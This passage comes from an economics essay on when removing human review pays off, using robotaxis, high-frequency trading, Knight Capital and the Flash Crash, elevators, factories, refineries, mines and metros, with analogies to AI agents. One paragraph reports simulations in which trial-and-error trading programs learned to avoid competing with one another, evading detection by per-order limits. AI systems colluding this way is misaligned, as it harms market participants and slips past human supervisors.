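Waymo took part in both studies, and neither provides much evidence about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even 300 million miles of average driving would produce only three or four. The evidence is also weaker for freeways, where Waymo offered no public rides until November 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of its cars had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police officers who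 were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was its second there that year. Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so on those roads it has gone back to a human on the loop. A specialist in the car isn't a complete safeguard. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

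#### What one accident cost Cruise

Cruise, controlled by GM, was Waymo's closest rival until October 2, 2023. That night in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of misrepresenting the accident. Cruise halted its driving nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The fines came to only about $2 million, but GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited competition and the cost of expansion, so the accident wasn't the only reason.

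In the break-even condition for review, L should therefore include the chance that an error ends the business. For Cruise, losing the business was a far larger loss than the fines. A firm that expects to lose its licence after a bad accident might keep a person in the driver's seat, but it could instead spend the money on better software and be honest with the regulator.

### What the driver costs

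A taxi company gains by removing the driver if

w > e + h / n

Here w is the driver's hourly pay, e is the extra hourly cost of a car that can drive itself, h is the hourly pay of a remote helper, and n is the staffing ratio (cars per helper). Waymo's helpers answer queries sent by a car, such as whether it may go around an obstacle, but the car remains in control of the driving.

Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that about 70 helpers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20 cars. In the following illustration, a driver costs $20 an hour and a helper $30. An ordinary car costs $40,000, a driverless one costs $140,000, and each lasts 20,000 hours on the road.

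| Cost per hour on the road | With a driver | Driverless, 43 cars per helper | Driverless, 15 cars per helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $2.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Driver | $20.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Remote helper | $0 | $0.70 | $2.00 |
| Total | $22.00 | $7.70 | $9.00 |

If the taxi averages 16 mph and has a passenger for half of its miles, it covers eight passenger miles an hour. The driver then costs $2.50 per passenger mile, while the sensors cost about 63 cents and the remote helper 9 cents, so replacing the driver with them saves roughly $1.80. Because the helper costs much less than the sensors, a company that already has 15 cars per helper gains little by cutting remote staff further.

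Helpers are only part of the staff, however. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers for each car. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost $90,000 per car annually, compared with $87,600 for a driver paid $20 an hour for 12 hours a day. At those rates, a company with that many workers would save nothing on labor by removing the driver.

#### Why one helper doesn't watch 400 cars

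By Hubbard's count, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, about once every 206 miles. At 16 mph, a car runs for nearly 13 hours between these stops. If each stop took two minutes of a helper's time, one helper could handle almost 400 cars according to Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula, nine times as many as in Waymo's published ratio.

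Part of the gap may come from requests that cars make without stopping. A firm also has to have enough staff for the busiest moments. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation at the same junctions at once. The backlog left some cars blocking the road while they waited. Anyone who runs thousands of copies of the same AI agent can expect similar peaks.

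#### From savings to profit

Waymo may save money on every ride and still lose a great deal overall. Hong reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If each additional car earned the $14.30 an hour shown as savings in the table and ran for 12 hours a day, covering that loss would take about 130,000 more cars. Fares would probably fall as the fleet grew, so even more cars would be needed. Cars also cost money to run when empty, and Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier.

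Alphabet can absorb such losses for years, which helps explain why so few companies have reached this stage. Owners push to remove the driver because they expect profits later, but investors can lose patience, as GM did.

Trucking companies may gain more per vehicle. Running an American truck cost $2.26 a mile in 2024, of which about $1 went to the driver's wages and benefits, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. The law also limits a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break. A driverless truck can keep going, so the owner spreads its cost over more miles.

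### Why a car owner wants something different

A private owner doesn't pay a driver, so a driverless car saves the owner time but no wages. Suppose someone drives for an hour a day and would pay $10 to have that hour free. Over ten years, the $100,000 of extra equipment in the example would cost about $27 per hour of driving. The taxi company uses the same equipment for 20,000 hours, so it pays $5 an hour for the equipment and saves $20 an hour in wages.

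The owner's break-even price of about $36,500 assumes the car can make every trip by itself. Waymo can serve one city, learn its streets and refuse a ride on a closed freeway. A car that drove itself only in Phoenix would be a good taxi but a poor purchase for someone who visits family in Denver. Supervised driving suits that owner better, since it works almost everywhere because the owner handles whatever it can't. At $99 a month, it also costs much less than $10 per hour of driving.

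Cheaper equipment could merge the two products. Baidu's latest taxi costs less than $30,000 to build, and Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which are cheap. If either approach proves safe over a wide enough area, carmakers could sell private cars that need no driver. Driver assistance would then have been a stage on the way to full autonomy, though a very long one for most owners.

This predicts that AI products will become fully autonomous first where a firm pays people by the hour for a narrow kind of work. An online shop with 50 refund clerks is like the taxi company. It can limit an AI agent to simple claims, as Waymo limits its cars to certain streets, and it keeps the wages it saves. A self-employed lawyer who uses AI to draft contracts is more like the car owner. The lawyer saves time but is still responsible for the result, and needs help with whatever case comes in next. A supplier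 may therefore sell supervised assistance to the lawyer for years while selling finished work to the shop.

Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need the driver to take over when asked, are a poor guide to how office software will do. A car at 65 mph can't wait 17 seconds for its driver to respond, but an AI agent that can't settle a refund claim can leave it open until Monday. Office software that works alone and asks for help when it gets stuck should therefore do much better than Level 3 cars have. It would be closer to Waymo's remote assistance, in which the car stops and asks a person for help.

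Moving from assistance to autonomy should also be easier for software than for cars. The lawyer and the shop can use the same underlying model, and neither has to buy $100,000 of sensors. A supplier that improves its assistant can offer the better model as an autonomous agent the same day. In that respect AI companies resemble Tesla more than Waymo. A customer who starts with supervised software may be able to stop supervising it by changing a setting.

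## Trading decisions too fast for human approval

Like a taxi company that removes its drivers, a trading firm can save wages by taking people out of its decisions. It also gains speed, which matters because an order that arrives a few millionths of a second late may earn nothing. If delay forces firms in any industry to give up human approval, it should do so in trading.

### From trading floors to algorithms

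Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes how most large markets have since become almost entirely electronic, and how this made trading cheaper.

A person can trade electronically without an algorithm, by choosing a price on a screen and clicking on it. Some algorithms decide what to buy, while others only split up an order that a fund manager has already decided on. Estimates of how much trading is algorithmic therefore depend on what they include.

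Market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) and high-frequency traders accounted for 45% of American share trading volume in 2025, according to Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*. Coalition Greenwich, a research firm, found that fund managers' equity desks put nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms. Futures trading is more automated. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reports a 2019 study by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, which found that the automated share ranged from under 70% for livestock to 91% for currencies.

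In the wider currency market, 59% of trading was electronic in April 2025, almost the same as three years earlier, according to BIS's *The FX trade execution landscape* (2025). The algorithmic share can be no higher than that, and people still arrange much of the non-electronic trading by voice. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, calls professional trading without algorithms "an exception" in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It counts an order as algorithmic if software sets its price, size or timing, even if a trader has to authorise it.

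### A race measured in microseconds

Suppose the price of a share index future jumps in Chicago. The shares in that index and the funds that track it are now worth more, but for a moment some firms are still offering them in New Jersey at the old price. Other firms race to buy at that price before the sellers can cancel their offers.

| Microseconds after the jump | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The price changes in Chicago |
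| About 4,000 | The news reaches New Jersey by microwave, and the fastest firm's order arrives almost at once |
| 5 to 10 later | The second-fastest firm's order arrives, too late |
| More than 200,000 | A person watching the screen begins to react |
| Several million | A person who has read the order approves it |

Aquilina and colleagues found that the most common gap between the faster and slower firm in a trading race on the London Stock Exchange was 5 to 10 microseconds. A human takes at least 20,000 times as long to react. Under Amdahl's law, a slow reviewer limits how much a firm gains from a faster machine, but the slower firm in a race gains nothing.

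In a 2015 paper, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim blamed these races on exchanges' practice of handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if every firm sees the same news at the same instant and has identical equipment, one order has to come first, and its sender wins the prize.

Let R be the yearly value of the prizes, N the number of equally fast firms and c what each spends on speed. Each firm earns R/N − c. Suppose four firms share $100 million, or $25 million each, and a faster link costs $10 million a year. The first firm to buy one takes the whole $100 million. The others then have to buy it too, after which each firm wins $25 million again and is $10 million worse off than before. None of them can give up the link, because that would save $10 million and lose $25 million. New firms have a reason to join as long as R/N exceeds c, so in the long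 run

N × c = R

With these numbers, ten firms would spend the entire $100 million on speed. Investors supply the money, because market makers who expect to lose some races charge everyone a little more to trade.

Aquilina and colleagues measured the races using nine weeks of messages from the London exchange in 2015. The messages included failed orders, which ordinary market data leave out, so the researchers could identify the losers of each race as well as the winner. A typical large British share had 537 races a day, about one a minute, and these races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, but the researchers estimate that races across the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

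These costs are small compared with what investors gained when trading became electronic. The races cost roughly 0.005% of the amount traded, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. This waste is a reason to improve electronic markets rather than bring back the trading floor.

Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at one price. Arriving a few microseconds earlier would then seldom matter, so firms would have to compete on price. Auctions of this kind became more common in European share trading between 2022 and 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*. But a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to approve an order, so this reform would end the race for speed without restoring human approval.

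### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published their joint findings that September. The findings are now collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

A mutual fund group began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 pm in New York on a day when prices were already volatile. Its algorithm was programmed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size, carried out partly by hand, had taken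 more than five hours.

By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), then chair of CME, the exchange group that runs this futures market. CME's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the futures price stopped falling and began to recover.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

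Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined every account that traded these futures that day in *The Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, while the slower market makers changed their behaviour as prices fell. The two groups together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the seller's orders were posted offers and half were for immediate sale. They suggested that the usual link between futures and share prices had broken down, which would have kept buyers in other markets from absorbing the sale.

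According to the official account, the expensive mistake was an instruction that set a target for volume but no limit on price. A person could have checked that instruction without time pressure. Human approval of each later order would have been slow and mostly pointless, because every order followed the instruction.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to old code called Power Peg, which the firm stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg broke large orders into small ones and stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted these shares and never tested whether Power Peg would still stop at the right point.

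In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code to replace an old program called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so any order sent to the eighth server with that switch on would start the old program.

Starting at about 8:01 am on August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight also received 212 customer orders that its system routed to Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled them.

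Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers started running Power Peg as well.

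In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. It merged with a rival the following year.

Knight had people supervising its trading, and they noticed the problem, but they had no quick way to find its source and no rule for when to disconnect. An automatic limit would have worked much better. The positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so at that rate a firm-wide stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

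Human review would also have been worthwhile a few days earlier, during installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the $460 million loss. If a second technician had needed an hour and cost $100, the check would have been worth making even with a one-in-four-million chance of preventing that loss.

### Limits set in advance

After the Flash Crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on rules to pause trading in a single stock when its price moves too far. In November 2010 it also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to block orders that are clearly wrong or exceed preset limits. Each broker's chief executive has to certify the controls every year. Knight was already subject to this rule when the firm failed, and it paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

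| Control | What people decide beforehand | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The largest order, the range of prices and the total exposure | Rejects orders outside the limits |
| Kill switch | Who may use it, and when | Cancels the firm's open orders |
| Circuit breaker | How far or how fast a price may move | Pauses the market |

CME now also has a control that halts trading if a price moves a set distance within a set time, as CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* (2023) explains. Across the American stock market, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. These longer pauses give people time to decide what to do, which CME's five-second pause hardly did.

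EU rules require firms to test an algorithm before they use it and after any material change. Their systems must also handle twice the peak traffic of the previous six months. A firm that rents an algorithm from a supplier remains responsible for it, which avoids some of the liability disputes that arise with AI agents elsewhere. ESMA adds that the firm should be able to shut the algorithm down without asking the supplier.

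A warning that a trader can dismiss is a poor substitute for a hard limit. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The rest triggered a pop-up with 711 warnings, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices fell sharply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority faulted the bank for having no control that would have rejected the whole order.

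ESMA and national regulators reviewed such controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had them, but ESMA says they differed widely and were "not always robust". How well limits work depends on the people who choose and maintain them, but those people can make their choices a few times a year, with time to think, instead of having to approve millions of trading decisions in a morning.

### Where people stayed

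People have kept more of the work on large trades. Suppose a fund wants to sell $100 million of shares in a company that normally trades $50 million a day. If other traders find out and the price drops 1% before the fund sells anything, the fund loses $1 million. A trader who spends a day quietly phoning possible buyers might cost $2,000, which pays for itself if the price improves by more than 0.002%. BIS says voice trading survives in currencies for the same reason, because it lets people make larger trades with less effect on the price. Algorithms compete for this business by splitting large orders into small pieces, and Markets Media reports that the average trade in American shares keeps shrinking.

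Trading software has less price data for bonds than for shares. A company usually has one main class of shares but may have dozens of bonds with different terms, and many of them go days without a trade. An algorithm then has no recent price to start from, while a dealer may know who owns the bond and who might want it. Participants in an industry panel described in SIFMA's *2025 CL Annual Seminar Debrief* (2025) stressed that bond markets differ from share markets and from one another. The dealer's advantage shrinks as more bonds trade electronically and leave a record of prices.

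Managers of discretionary funds choose investments by judgement and often hold them for months or years, so an hour's delay costs little. They also have to judge events with few precedents, such as whether a new chief executive will rescue a company. They can leave the timing of each purchase to an algorithm and still decide what to buy. The main threat to their jobs has been competition from index funds, which copy a list of shares and charge much less. Index funds now hold more American money than funds whose managers pick investments.

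Client trust matters most in personal advice. Robo-advisers are online services whose software chooses a mix of investments and keeps it balanced. Betterment opened as an automated service in 2010 and added human advisers in 2017, two years after Vanguard launched a service that combined software with human advisers. A nervous client may want a person to explain why selling everything after a crash is a bad idea. An extra annual fee of 0.15% on $200,000 brings in $300, enough for perhaps two hours of an adviser's time. The same fee on $10,000 brings in $15, so services have a reason to reserve human advice for richer clients.

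Hybrid advice is partly automated, but the adviser doesn't usually approve the software's trades. The client pays for reassurance and help with decisions such as when to retire.

### Language models in trading

Language models are too slow for races to trade first. A model that answers in one second takes about 100,000 times as long as the gap between winner and loser in a typical race. If language-model agents take over trading work, they are more likely to start with reading company reports and choosing investments, where people have kept their jobs because a short delay makes little difference.

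Financial firms were still cautious in 2025. Most firms using machine learning in derivatives markets applied it to risk management, fraud detection, operations and compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*. SIFMA's panel also described firms as comfortable with AI in low-risk uses.

In a public contest that autumn, a company called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human approval. Two made money and four lost heavily, with GPT-5 losing more than half its stake. The contest lasted less than three weeks and allowed trading with borrowed money, so luck had a large effect. Newer models have since replaced all six. The contest shows that developers can already connect such agents to a live market, but it is weak evidence of how well today's models would trade.

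The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji identified a different risk. In their simulations, trading programs that learned by trial and error came to avoid competing with one another, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. Each of their orders might fall within every pre-trade limit, so human supervisors would need time and data to look for a pattern across many firms.

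ESMA's 2026 briefing extends the existing approach to AI. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested change. Firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, as Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes. The briefing isn't binding, and a language model's decision is much harder to explain than a fixed rule. But the briefing doesn't call for a person to approve each order.

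### Which tasks reward speed

Review breaks even only when p × d × L > c + k, where k is the cost of delay. In the speed race, k is as large as the whole prize. Even without the delay, a reviewer who costs $4 per decision would cost more than they save in a race worth £2 unless the rare errors were enormous, and automatic limits deal with those more cheaply.

A few other AI tasks also happen too fast for a person to approve each decision. Card-screening software has to approve or decline a payment while the customer stands at the till. An agent defending a computer network may need to cut off an intruder within seconds, and a power grid's control system has to respond to a sudden fault even faster. People can still set limits for these systems, test them and study their mistakes afterwards.

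Most office work, such as handling refunds, job applications and draft contracts, loses almost no value if it waits an hour for review, so firms that stop reviewing it can't justify that by pointing to high-frequency trading. Installing new software isn't urgent either, and a faulty installation led to Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012.

But agents could create new races. If thousands of shopping agents try to buy the same concert tickets and the seller serves whoever comes first, agents that don't stop to ask the customer will have an advantage. The seller could instead accept requests for a day and draw lots. Customers would then have time to approve the purchase, and nobody would gain by having a faster agent.

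## Automation in factories, mines, metros and elevators

Building owners removed elevator operators to save wages. They weren't competing on speed, since passengers can wait a few seconds. An elevator is also easier to automate than a car because it runs on rails in a closed shaft. If full autonomy arrives first where the owner controls the surroundings, elevators, factories, mines and metros should have had it long before cars on city streets. Many did, but often decades after the technology first appeared, and some owners still pay people to watch the machines.

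### The elevator operator

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010. Many had disappeared, usually because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a new technology made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Only elevator operators had disappeared largely because a machine took over their work.

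Inventors were filing patents for push-button control by 1887, according to historian Lee Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* in Elevator World. Private houses had push-button elevators in the 1890s, and small apartment buildings followed. These elevators suited only quiet buildings because the car answered one call at a time, riders opened and closed the doors by hand, and the car stopped level with the floor only if it moved slowly.

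In 1925, engineers at Otis, a leading elevator manufacturer, applied for patents on a system that picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. One version had no operator. In another, for busier buildings, the car stopped at the right floors by itself, but an operator still pressed the buttons and closed the doors. Gray writes in Elevator World that this version's crowded control panel showed the inventors' reluctance to remove the operator completely.

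The cost of operators already gave owners a good reason to try automatic elevators. Gray cites an estimate from 1927 that two apartment-house elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Some buildings used operators during rush hours and push buttons for the rest of the day. By 1936, nearly 60% of elevators in the Bronx were automatic, according to a New Zealand newspaper article archived in Papers Past. The same article described automatic elevators as unsuitable for skyscrapers, and Manhattan still relied mainly on operators.

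Office towers could not switch to self-service elevators until a system could handle rush hour. Time's *Goods & Services* described an Otis system at an insurance company in Evanston, Illinois, that sent more cars up in the morning and down at quitting time. Otis said it made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time, and it cost only 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators. On a $200,000 installation, the difference would be $5,000, or about 15 months' pay for Gray's four operators.

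Passengers also had to accept automatic elevators. On a podcast quoted by Gizmodo, Gray said people would walk into a car with no operator and walk straight out again. *The New Yorker*, quoted in Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, expected owners to keep operators in automatic elevators, and so pay for both, until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing".

Gizmodo treats a 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators as the turning point. It kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. The strike gave building owners another reason to want elevators without operators, but nothing on the market was yet suitable for busy towers. New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950. By 1963 it had 10,000, according to their union's president in a news story reposted by Realtime1960s. That decline of about 9% a year fits the arrival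 of better control systems more closely than it fits the strike.

Unions probably slowed the switch to automatic elevators. In 1953 a Chicago union that represented 4,000 operators and starters campaigned against them, as a cutting in the Pessimists Archive shows. In a case summarised in Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Replace Manually Operated Elevator with Automatic Elevator*, a housing regulator let a landlord convert an elevator only if the operators became doormen and the number of staff stayed the same, so the landlord saved no wages.

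### Factories that automated too much

General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment in the 1980s, partly to catch up with Japanese rivals. Its Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Some sprayed paint on one another or fitted the wrong parts, and the line stopped while engineers looked for the fault.

At the same time, GM and Toyota were running a joint venture in Fremont, California. It used ordinary equipment, Toyota's methods and many workers from a GM plant that had closed there. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos put its assembly time at 19 hours a car, compared with 31 at an older GM plant in Massachusetts. Neither plant was highly automated, so the gap reflects management more than machinery. But they also found that badly organised high-tech plants removed about as many workers from the line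 as they added in technicians and support staff.

Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and made a similar mistake there. It had planned to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017 on a highly automated line, but built fewer than 10,000 in the first quarter of 2018. Elon Musk admitted in April that Tesla had automated too much, adding that "humans are underrated". One robot, meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, kept failing to pick them up, and Tesla eventually found that the cars didn't need the mats. Tesla reached 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, after taking out a complicated network of conveyors, putting people back on some steps and setting up another assembly line in a tent.

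Both companies controlled almost everything around their robots, but small faults can still stop an assembly line. If a line has 100 stations in a row, each works 99% of the time, and any failure stops them all, the line runs only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per station, it runs 90% of the time. Stocks of half-finished cars between stations reduce this effect but cost money. A worker who can push a crooked part into place may therefore be worth far more than the wage saved by replacing them with a robot that can't.

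Toyota's production method includes ways to stop work when something goes wrong. In 1924 Sakichi Toyoda, whose son founded the carmaker, completed a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke, so one worker could look after dozens of looms. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button. A team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. People step in when something looks wrong, rather than approving each weld, and then try to find the cause so that it doesn't happen again.

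Toyota has also kept some work manual in order to learn from it. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 areas in its Japanese plants where people made parts by hand, and that what they learned had helped cut waste in crankshaft production by 10%. This practice addresses Bainbridge's worry about operators who never do the work themselves.

#### How many factories run without people

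A few factories run unstaffed. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has used robots to build robots since 2001, in sections that can run for up to 30 days with no one present. Many machine shops load metal in the evening and leave the machines to cut it overnight.

No statistical agency appears to count unstaffed factories, but robot numbers suggest that such factories are rare. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the world's stock of industrial robots at 5 million in 2025, more than double that of seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. There are still many employees for every robot, according to the federation's latest density figures, reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

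| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | Employees per robot |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 9 |
| Singapore | 873 | 11 |
| Germany | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 452 | 22 |
| United States | 323 | 31 |
| China | 193 | 52 |
| World | 152 | 66 |

Average robot density doesn't show whether a few factories are unstaffed, and it leaves out the many automatic machines that aren't robots. It also depends on how statisticians count employees. The International Federation of Robotics put China at 470 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023, then at 166 for 2024, after China issued new labour data. Its previous edition put South Korea at 1,220. Comparing editions is therefore not a reliable way to infer a trend.

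Most robots work without anyone approving their movements, in factories where people do the rest of the work. Such partial automation can replace most of the labour in a task. Bessen notes that in the 19th century machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose because cloth became cheaper and people bought much more of it.

### Refineries and their operators

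Oil flows through pipes, so a refinery doesn't need a robot that can pick things up. Texaco put a digital computer in control of part of its refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, in 1959. Much of the routine work in a modern refinery consists of simple control loops. A sensor measures a temperature, say, and software compares it with a target that people have set. The difference is the error, and the usual rule for correcting it is

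valve setting = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of error

The a term responds to the current error, the b term removes a small error that persists, and the c term slows the correction before it overshoots. Engineers choose a, b and c for each loop, and a large refinery has thousands of loops. The loops adjust their valves all day without human approval, while some operators watch from a control room and others walk round the plant. These operators are humans on the loop, and refineries have kept them for more than 60 years.

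Start-up is one reason, because settings that work at full flow may not work in a half-empty unit, some instruments are outside their normal range, and people have to open certain valves by hand. One study of the process industries, cited by the US Chemical Safety Board, found that half of safety incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. The level instrument gave a false reading, a separate high-level alarm failed, and the single control-room operator was responsible for three units. The resulting explosion killed 15 people.

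The accident is as much an argument for better instruments as for more operators. Refineries also have separate safety systems that shut a unit down automatically if pressure or temperature passes a safe limit. Much of the operators' value comes from acting before a shutdown is triggered, by finding out why a pump is vibrating or a reading has drifted, since an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and leads to another risky start-up.

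Since 1992, American safety rules have required plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for start-up and emergency shutdown. The procedures must assign responsibility for shutdown to qualified operators. The rules therefore depend on operators being present, but they don't specify how many a plant needs.

Removing operators wouldn't save much anyway. Suppose a refinery processes 200,000 barrels a day and earns $10 on each, or $2 million a day. Keeping one more operator on duty around the clock takes about five people and costs perhaps $750,000 a year. The refinery recovers that cost if the operator prevents nine hours of lost production a year.

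### Driverless trucks in mines

A mine owner can decide who enters the pit, build roads to suit driverless trucks and put a transmitter on every other vehicle. The trucks repeat much the same trip all day. Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, launched its driverless system commercially in 2008 and has put more than 1,000 of its largest driverless trucks into service, according to Pitts (2026).

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including some that are equipped to run autonomously but may still have drivers. China had 3,843 of them. Mining Technology reported that China had 562 in July 2024 and 2,090 a year later, though better tracking may explain part of the rise. Australia, which started much earlier, went from 927 to 1,024 in the year to July 2025.

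The mining company Rio Tinto calculated that each of its driverless trucks in Australia worked about 700 hours more in 2016 than an ordinary truck, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less. Driverless trucks work longer mostly because they don't stop for breaks or shift changes. If an ordinary truck works 6,000 hours a year, the extra 700 hours are a 12% increase. Pitts writes that Komatsu's customers also report 13% lower maintenance costs. All these figures come from companies that want to sell driverless trucks or justify their investment in them, and independent measurements are scarce.

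Staff have moved from the cab to control rooms. Rio Tinto's is in Perth, about 1,500 km from its iron ore mines. If running one truck around the clock takes five drivers, running 25 takes 125. If one controller could watch all 25 trucks, five controllers working in shifts would replace the 125 drivers. The mine would still have to hire technicians for the trucks and the radio network.

Despite these savings, autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines make up only about 4.2% of key mining equipment, according to an estimate in Mining Technology. Fixed costs help explain the low share. Suppose a control room and radio network cost $20 million, each truck costs $1 million to convert, and each truck needs five drivers who cost $120,000 a year each. Ignoring the cost of new staff, a mine with 50 trucks spends $70 million and saves $30 million a year, so it recovers its money in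 a little over two years. A mine with five trucks needs more than eight years. If drivers cost only $20,000 a year, even the large mine needs 14 years. Wages alone don't explain the rapid growth of automated mining in China, where the government has promoted it since 2020.

Operators can't fully control a driverless vehicle's surroundings while people share the road with it. In 2014, a driverless truck at an Australian iron ore mine turned across the path of a water cart and the two collided. The cart's driver hadn't known which way the truck would go.

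### Metros without drivers

On a metro, platform doors and a fenced track can keep nearly everyone out of a train's way. Lille, in northern France, opened a line with no staff aboard in 1983. The total length of such lines passed 1,000 km worldwide in 2018, according to UITP, the international public transport association, but that was still only about 7% of the world's metro network. The total has grown a good deal since. Riyadh alone opened six driverless lines, totalling 176 km, in the five weeks to early January 2025.

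Riyadh built its metro from scratch. Few cities have converted an old line to driverless trains, and the conversion of Line 1 in Paris, which had run with drivers since 1900, shows why. Between 2007 and 2012, its operator, RATP, added platform doors, new signalling and new trains while keeping the line open, so crews did much of the work at night. The project cost about €600 million. If it eliminated 200 driver jobs that each cost €60,000 a year, the savings on wages alone would take 50 years to cover that cost.

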